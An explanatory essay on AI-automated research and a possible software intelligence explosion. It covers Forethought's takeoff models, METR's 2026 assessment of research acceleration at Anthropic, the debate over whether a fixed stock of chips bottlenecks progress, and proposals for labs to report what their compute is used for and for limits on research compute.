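Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. For software, they collect estimates of how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Training an image-recognition system to a given level took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language translation, two analyses found doubling times of four and six months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, while an informal analysis found that the cost of running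 a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running language models. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

Small errors in these figures matter a lot because the estimate of r is so close to 1. Epoch AI's 95% range for language-model training runs from five to 14 months. If research effort had doubled every eight months, that range alone would put r between 0.57 and 1.6.

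The method also ignores that labs were buying many more chips during those years. Some of the progress that the headcount comparison credits to researchers probably came from having more compute for experiments, which makes r look too high for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. But efficiency figures miss most new abilities, such as following instructions rather than just continuing a text. Eth and Davidson think these abilities may have mattered more than efficiency, which would make the estimate too low.

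In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden adjust for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming smarter over time, and give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In the simple model, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last if r were 0.4, and 39% less time if r were 3.6. They give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation, which follows almost directly from the range they chose, because 58% of their distribution for r lies above 1.

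### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden start from the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The speed-up is much smaller than 900 because the extra researchers share the same compute and get in each other's way. Much of the evidence for the speed-up is opinion, including a survey in which five AI researchers' answers implied that software progress would be 10 times faster, or 28 times faster when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately.

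Their equations refine the simple model by adding p, which measures how well extra labour turns into progress when many researchers work in parallel. Each new doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, which matches the simple model when p is 1. If p is 0.5 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes only about 6% less time than the last. A lower p makes the acceleration gentler but does not change whether it happens.

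Davidson and Houlden also set a ceiling between six and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. In their model, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. At their median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, that takes five or six of about 33 doublings. They assume software recently doubled every three months and then speeds up eightfold, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. Progress would accelerate for about two months and then gradually slow down.

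They forecast a chance of about 60% that the loop fits at least three years of AI progress into a year or less, and about 40% that it does so within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within a year and 10% within four months. A year of progress means a year of overall progress at the recent rate, from chips and software together. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

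A lab could therefore reach the three-year mark even if progress didn't accelerate after the initial speed-up. Software progress at six times the old pace for a year would be enough, and their median estimate of the first-day speed-up is eight times. The 60% forecast depends at least as much on that initial speed-up as on r. Reaching the ten-year mark would require returns that stay high for a long time and a distant ceiling, which is why they think it unlikely.

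The simulation assumes no growth in compute, which Davidson and Houlden call conservative. Its forecast could also be too high, because it leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal review and assumes that capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the specific numbers and describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the MIRI paper) doubt that such a loop would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or just over three doublings.

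Compute laws would already cover a company in this position. In estimating the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations to train, a hundred times the state threshold. But the state laws require a risk summary only every three months. At 11 days per doubling, a lab in these simulations would improve its software more than two-hundredfold between summaries.

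### What METR measured at Anthropic

No lab has shown that AI can do all of its research, but AI already does enough of it that outsiders can try to measure the effect. In 2026 Anthropic let one outside group, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), do so. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it access and free use of their models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and on November 5 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

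The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with staff. The list of data that thezvi reprints in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute in each area, headcount, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests.

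Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3x or near 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Part of the gain comes from models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi notes that Anthropic's estimate before the newest internal models was about 1.7.

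Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

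METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but no faster than before. The finding does not show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic was expanding its compute quickly and METR compared one period of expansion with another.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does not yet work alone. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts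 of model training, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Such answers are hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

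METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in the result.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material, which included a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

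Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other labs how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

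McCandlish is right that a published list of the most effective methods would help every competitor, but that does not explain every omission. A growth rate reveals much less than a method, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish its overall estimate, which was a growth rate. The public can partly check the 1.9 figure because it rests on benchmark scores, but has no way to check the 80% figure.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. It did so partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore gives the public no outside account of how Anthropic uses its chips.

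On the same day, METR published a review of how Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up in August. Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

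The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, uses it as a threshold. Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing the research. The threshold depends on the pace of research, not the number of operations in a training run, so a lab with no new chips could cross it. But Anthropic set the threshold and takes the first measurement.

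### Other explanations for the same year

AI agents may not be the cause of the recent speedup in Anthropic's benchmark scores. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025. Each lab's pace has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

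METR accepts some of this, and lists an unusually slow early rate at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The disagreement is mostly about 2026. If reinforcement learning fully explains the fast pace, progress should slow as the easy gains from it run out. METR thinks AI assistance is now the main reason the pace has held up, but Anthropic removed the evidence for that view.

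dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replots METR's chart and suggests that a single large jump with the Mythos family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the points well. With so few models, the data cannot easily separate a jump from a steeper trend. The difference matters for a forecast, because a lab may get a jump only once.

Evidence from a second lab makes an explanation specific to Anthropic less likely. OpenAI has published results for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of its own code. The results are given in log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, for METR, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen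 by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI took these measurements on models straight after pre-training, so later reinforcement learning cannot explain them, but more compute in pre-training might. OpenAI had reduced pre-training compute for GPT-5, and Epoch AI expected it to grow again with GPT-6. If it did, some of the sharp turn in early 2026 comes from larger runs. The sample is also all code, so a lab that put more code into its training data would do better on it without improving as much elsewhere.

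### From twice as fast to a takeoff

The day after the Anthropic assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace means AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by about ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress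 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace rises every month. She arrives at about ten times the labour.

Cotra's result is close to the 12-fold figure Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are uncertain, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If labour accounted for only a third of research and compute for the rest, the same steps would require eight to 27 times the labour. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

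She then asks what happens if the speed-up compounds, with faster research producing better AI, which speeds up research again. What she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within a year. This is the loop with r above 1, but it starts before full automation. A doubling of pace is not by itself evidence of that loop, because a lab that suddenly gained a large AI workforce would also speed up if r were 0.8, and would then slow down again. Evidence of the loop would require the rate of progress to keep rising, and AECI so far shows one change of slope. METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and it lists them among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

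People also limit the loop while they still do part of the work. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast, however good the AI became at its share. The simple model applies fully only once humans do none of the research. Until then, progress can accelerate as AI takes over more of the work, a process that r does not describe.

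Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* examines how close AI is to taking over that remaining share. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. By that measure, Claude Mythos Preview could do four-hour tasks with 80% success in early 2026. Naam compares such figures with data that OpenAI and Google have released on real work inside their companies. In that work, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and broken tools.

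Naam finds that estimates of the length of task AI can handle, when based on benchmark scores, are 33 times too long for OpenAI's models and 41 times too long for Google's. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known account of a fast takeoff, is more than 100 times too long. He also finds that the task length OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This slow growth matters more than the gap because, as Naam says, a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, and AI would close it in a little over two years at one doubling every four months.

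His data are compatible with METR's finding because he measures what AI can finish on its own, while METR measures how fast a whole company improves with people checking the work. An agent that reliably completes only 16-minute tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time by doing hundreds of them. But his data count against the idea that the human share is about to disappear. They come from OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

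Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related distinction between weak and strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor on its own, which he thinks has never happened. He reads METR's result as good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually write the specifications.

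The distinction helps in deciding whether people still control the process, but is less useful for deciding whether compute rules are enough, because a lab can improve its models very quickly while people still choose the goals. Ball accepts this, and thinks weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year than any so far and make the strongest systems more dangerous. He supports audits and outside evaluators inside the labs, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety research depends on it too.

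Ball also questions how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from software. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the agents that write code, design experiments and generate training data run on inference compute, which every leading lab has greatly expanded since METR's baseline period. If he is right, part of Anthropic's extra research labour came from its new chips. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert the same capacity from customers, experiments or training runs.

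## How far a fixed stock of chips limits research

AI agents can propose changes to a model much faster than a lab can test them. To test a change, the lab compares a model trained with it to one trained without it, and both training runs take chips. Sceptics of a software-driven takeoff think this need for chips would stall it. In their view, once the agents had filled the cluster with tests, more agents or cleverer ones would add little, and a limit on new chips would slow even a lab that had handed all its research to AI.

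Tom Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but he calls limited compute one of the strongest objections to it. His *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) imagines a sceptic who argues that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether their ideas work. A lab can waste fewer chip-hours on badly designed experiments, but only up to a point. As ideas get harder to find, each gain takes more experiments than the one before, and progress on a fixed number of chips slows down. An earlier Forethought report by Eth and Davidson had accepted that limited experiments would slow progress, as would the months it can take to train each new generation of models.

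Even the fast-takeoff scenario AI 2027 assumes that compute for experiments limits research, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Epoch AI's newsletter. The dispute is about how much, which depends on whether labour (thinking by people or AI) can replace compute.

### Two formulas for research output

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a simple formula for the speed of algorithmic progress: labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute means chips for experiments, and both inputs start at 1. If both double, progress is twice as fast. If compute stays fixed, progress is 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labour and 12.6 times as fast with a hundred times the labour.

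Greenblatt offers the formula only for increases of less than about 30x, so the hundredfold case is outside its range. He is also unsure of the exponents and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, so tenfold labour could give 5 times the progress or only 2. By an increase in labour he means the whole staff working faster. Extra people or agents working in parallel are worth much less, so running ten times as many agents does not give a lab ten times the labour.

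In Greenblatt's formula labour always helps, though by less and less. A more general formula allows for a ceiling:

progress = (0.55 L^p + 0.45 C^p)^(1/p)

L is labour, C is research compute, and p describes how easily one can replace the other. As p approaches 0, the result approaches Greenblatt's formula. When p is negative, labour and compute are complements, so each is of little use without the other. If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and progress approaches 0.45^(1/p). That ceiling is about 4.9x at p = −0.5 and about 54x at p = −0.2.

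The table works through these cases with research compute fixed. The figures are illustrations of the formulas and not forecasts.

| Labour | Greenblatt's formula | p = −0.2 | p = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.5x | 3.1x | 2.6x |
| 100x | 12.6x | 7.5x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 45x | 14x | 4.6x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 54x | 4.9x |

At ten times the labour, the highest figure in the table is less than 40% above the lowest, but at a thousand times the labour it is about ten times the lowest. Evidence from today's labs, where AI has raised labour by perhaps a few times, is therefore little help in judging which column is right for a full takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's median forecast, an eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour, falls between the two columns that have ceilings.

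### Davidson's replies

Economists have estimated p for other industries. Davidson quotes a post in which Epoch AI borrowed a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to p of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that, if the figure held for AI research, a software-driven takeoff would fizzle out before it improved efficiency tenfold. Davidson puts the ceiling in that case at about six times today's speed. He has heard of estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between roughly 2x and 100x. (He weights labour and compute equally, so his ceilings are a little lower than those in the table.)

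Davidson doubts that these figures carry over to a takeoff. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover the effect of adding more workers, but not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers at first, but later find ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

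These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing numbers, but they leave p for AI research unknown. His reply about experiments goes further. If a lab's software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models it tests are no more capable than before. The sceptic's argument assumes a fixed number of experiments, but the feedback loop would raise that number.

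The simple model of the loop, in which progress accelerates if r is above 1, assumes that each doubling of software doubles the research done per day. If better software instead adds only labour and Greenblatt's formula holds, each doubling multiplies daily research by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 22% longer than the last, compared with 11% less time in the simple model, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1.8. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs in the same proportion, the simple model holds again. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum essay, finds in a similar calculation that if compute accounts for about two thirds of progress, the returns fall to about a third, which takes them below 1. Davidson and Houlden's range for r already allows for compute limits, so neither adjustment should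 be applied to it.

A sceptic could object that research depends on near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a lab's largest training runs, rather than on small ones, and that a fixed cluster can run only a limited number of these. Davidson replies that labs may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

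His last argument concerns the maximum possible speed-up. If a lab suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers, they could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the system. He finds it implausible that they would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would do so less than thirtyfold. He therefore puts p most likely between −0.2 and 0, where compute would not limit progress much until late in the takeoff. He gives a 10–40% chance that efficiency gains multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year without new hardware, but says that bottlenecks could set in much sooner than he expects. The argument also rests heavily on his intuition about how much a superhuman workforce could do, and a sceptic can reject that intuition.

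### Estimates from AI companies

Until recently, most models made an assumption about how far a fixed stock of chips limits research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, used the equivalent of p = 0 as its main case, then tested how its results changed if scientists were harder to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers. It acknowledges that compute for experiments could hold progress back, but leaves a full account of compute to later work.

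Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at AI companies. This elasticity equals 1/(1 − p). A value above 1 means labour and compute can replace each other, and a value below 1 means they are complements. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by spending a smaller share of their money on wages, they are using compute in place of people. On that basis, Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on research.

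Another estimate used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run in place of compute. These experiments have become more expensive because the largest runs keep growing, yet companies spent a larger share of their spending on them, as expected if experiments and researchers are complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was −0.10. Since this elasticity cannot be negative, the natural reading is that it is about zero, in which case extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

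The same companies' spending thus supports opposite conclusions depending on whether small experiments are good enough. Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu warn that companies choose staff and compute together, that much of the variation comes from the growth of training runs, and that their model treats all researchers as equally able. The second estimate also fits poorly with the last ten years, when near-frontier experiments became scarcer but progress continued. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes settling the question with randomised trials that compare research teams given different compute budgets. These would give much better evidence than spending data, although only a lab has the chips and teams to run them at the relevant scale.

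### What past innovations cost

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how much compute researchers had used to develop the ideas in today's models. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with detailed public documentation. For each technique, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

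Many of the 36 techniques took little computation to develop. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight GPUs. The imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips performs that many in one second. Nine of the techniques took almost no operations, because they produce mathematically the same result more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. Such techniques can still need a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 Nvidia H100s.

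Barnett then simulated compute caps by counting how many of the techniques would have fit under each one. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

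However, the requirements are rising. Excluding techniques that took almost no operations, the operations used grew 2.5x a year and the hardware 2.1x, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3x. If the trends continue to 2028, the median technique will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The imaginary cluster would need about seven hours for 10^24 operations, so it could run about 1,260 such projects a year if it did nothing else. At the same growth rate, it could run about 500 median projects in 2029 and 200 in 2030. A fixed stock of chips would be ample at first but increasingly limiting, unless the requirements grew mostly because researchers had more chips to use.

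Barnett's figures cover only successes. They exclude failed experiments, early exploration and much of the later checking that an idea still holds in a large model, so the research took more compute than they show, perhaps much more. They also exclude reinforcement learning and anything the closed labs have not published. However, researchers under a cap would have found ways to test their ideas with less compute, so the simulation underestimates what they could have done.

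Being unable to test ideas at scale could be the more serious limit. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, cuts the memory a model needs while it processes text. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers first tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes like this, which become more valuable as runs get larger. A lab that could not make its runs larger would miss the further gains from such changes. This also weakens Davidson's point about the past ten years, since algorithmic progress may have kept up because training runs kept growing.

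The same Epoch AI article says that better data may account for most software progress, though its estimates are very uncertain. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Davidson's organisation, Forethought, concludes that a data shortage would slow a takeoff but not stop it.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from chips

Anthropic was adding chips throughout the period in which METR credited AI with perhaps 80% of the company's speed-up. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's own share is below half.

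Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They then have K times as many ideas to test, so each research chip is worth more. A sensible lab adds chips until the next one is worth no more than it costs. Under Greenblatt's formula, if every chip costs the same, the lab stops when research compute has also grown K times. Progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and labour gets 55% of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to the 80% of the speed-up that METR assigned to AI. It credits 44 points to AI and 36 to research compute, and leaves the remaining 20% of the speed-up unexplained.

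According to Barlark, Tadepalli relies partly on METR's interviews with Anthropic staff. One described trying ten ideas at once to see which work, and another said that ideas and compute now limit the work, while code no longer does. He also notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from research compute. METR reported no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next 12 months, but he takes that to mean Anthropic can keep adding more compute.

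The weak point is the assumption that each additional research chip costs the same. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false, because a lab has to buy extra research chips or take them from training runs and customers, and the cheapest sources run out first. By his figures, labour's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. In that case, ten times the labour would justify only about twice the research chips. If labour and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, labour's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold per doubling, because extra ideas are worth little without chips to test them.

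Anthropic's accounts give some support to both sides. Chips that serve paying customers earn far more than they cost, so moving them to research would have been expensive. Yet spending on training, research and internal use had grown about fivefold in a year. But research compute can explain faster progress only if it grew faster than before, and two half-years of accounts are too few to show whether it did.

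According to Barlark, Tadepalli also answers two other objections. One is that Anthropic may have been slow to move chips to research. Tadepalli replies that for labour to be credited with 80% of the joint gain, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and he would be shocked if a leading lab were so careless about its most important budget. He seems right about chips the lab already had, but his argument is weaker for new capacity, which labs order a year or more ahead.

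The other objection is that labour might matter much more than Greenblatt assumes, with a labour-to-compute split nearer 90 to 10. Tadepalli replies that, by Epoch AI's estimates, AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and that if they spend in proportion to what each input contributes, labour's weight is below 0.55. This is hard to check for Anthropic, because Epoch AI could not separate out the company's staff costs in its spending breakdown, which also covers two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

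Tadepalli considers it possible that METR credited AI with the effect of extra research chips, on the grounds that Anthropic had a use for them only because of AI. The two estimates would then agree on the facts and differ only in how they assign credit. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms from the public report, as Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* notes.

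For a lab that can't add chips, it matters whether a speedup came from labour alone or also from more research compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour did that alone, it grew about 5.3 times, though METR guesses 3.5 times in a July note (2026) and Cotra's later figure is about ten. In that case, a lab with a fixed stock loses the third that comes from larger runs and starts out at about 1.7 times its old pace. If Tadepalli is right, labour and research compute each grew 2.5 times. Labour alone would then make algorithms improve only 1.7 times as fast. The overall pace on a fixed stock would be about 1.1 times the old one, so the AI help would do little more than make up for the missing chips.

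### What a freeze on chip purchases would do

A freeze would slow research under all of these assumptions, though by very different amounts. As before, the figures in the table are illustrative. They are for a lab where AI has raised labour a hundredfold and research compute would have quadrupled without the freeze. The row for near-perfect substitutes uses Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, and the last row uses their near-zero estimate for large experiments.

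| Assumption | Pace with chips frozen | Pace with 4x research compute | Loss from the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitutes (elasticity 2.58) | 41x | 45x | 9% |
| Greenblatt's formula | 12.6x | 23.5x | 46% |
| Complements, p = −0.2 | 7.5x | 18x | 59% |
| Complements, p = −0.5 | 3.9x | 12.8x | 69% |
| Progress needs large experiments one for one | 1x | 4x | 75% |

If labour can easily replace compute, a freeze barely slows the lab, and regulators would need other tools. In the three middle rows, the freeze cuts the lab's speed by roughly half to two thirds, but the lab still moves several times faster than it did before AI did the research. The freeze cancels the whole gain only in the last row. In Davidson's preferred range, between −0.2 and 0, the lab loses about half its speed.

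The more a fixed stock of chips slows research, the more a lab gains from extra research compute. Anthropic could have raised its research compute by up to about half by cutting off its customers. In the table's case with p = −0.5, that would make research 43% faster, compared with 20% under Greenblatt's formula. A lab could also rent chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses outside those labs, so a freeze on purchases alone would leave a large supply available to rent. Even a freeze on both purchases and rentals would not stop a lab from moving chips it already has from customers to research.

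Limits on research use would close that route. Once AI does most of the research, they would also spare the regulator from having to know how well labour replaces compute, which nobody knows at present. AI agents run on chips, as experiments do, and a freeze holds the total fixed but lets the lab divide it between the two however it likes. If a regulator halved the compute available for both together, progress would roughly halve in either formula, whatever the value of p, because both inputs would shrink. Tadepalli's result leads him to favour rules that restrict research compute, and the AI Futures Project has proposed caps of this kind.

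Like a training-compute threshold, a fixed limit on research use would weaken as software improves, and regulators would have to keep lowering it.

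## Reporting and capping what compute is used for

To limit how much compute a lab puts into research, a regulator has to know how much it puts in now, and no law in force makes a lab report that figure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each lab regularly publish what share of its compute goes to each use, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Labs or governments could then limit the share that goes to making models more capable. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published the proposal in November 2026.

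A lab would have to file these reports whether or not it bought chips or started a large training run. If it moved 20,000 chips from serving customers to running experiments, the next report would show the change.

### From chip-hours to a published split

Over two weeks, the imaginary cluster's 100,000 chips supply 33.6 million chip-hours, and the lab would have to account for all of them.

The lab would start by logging every workload in one database. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also list the code and datasets, links to any jobs it started, and the AI agent that launched it, if any. For inference, it would list the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and whether the results feed into training. The lab would also keep the transcripts, except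 for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data.

The links between jobs are useful because agents now start many of the jobs. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method, the agent may launch 50 experiments overnight. Without the links, an auditor would find 50 jobs with little to explain why they were run.

Next, the lab converts its chips to a common unit, such as the work of one Nvidia H100. Suppose a lab has 60,000 old chips and 40,000 new ones, and each new chip does the work of three old ones. If research uses all of the new chips and none of the old ones, it takes 40% of the chip-hours but 67% of the computing. A lab could make its research look smaller by choosing convenient conversion ratios, so Dean and Larsen want every report to include the ratios.

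AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the workloads into capability research and everything else. The lab also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, broken machines and new machines not yet switched on. The first column of figures below is Dean and Larsen's example of a finished report, and the second is their example for the same lab after it has moved compute away from capability research.

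| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

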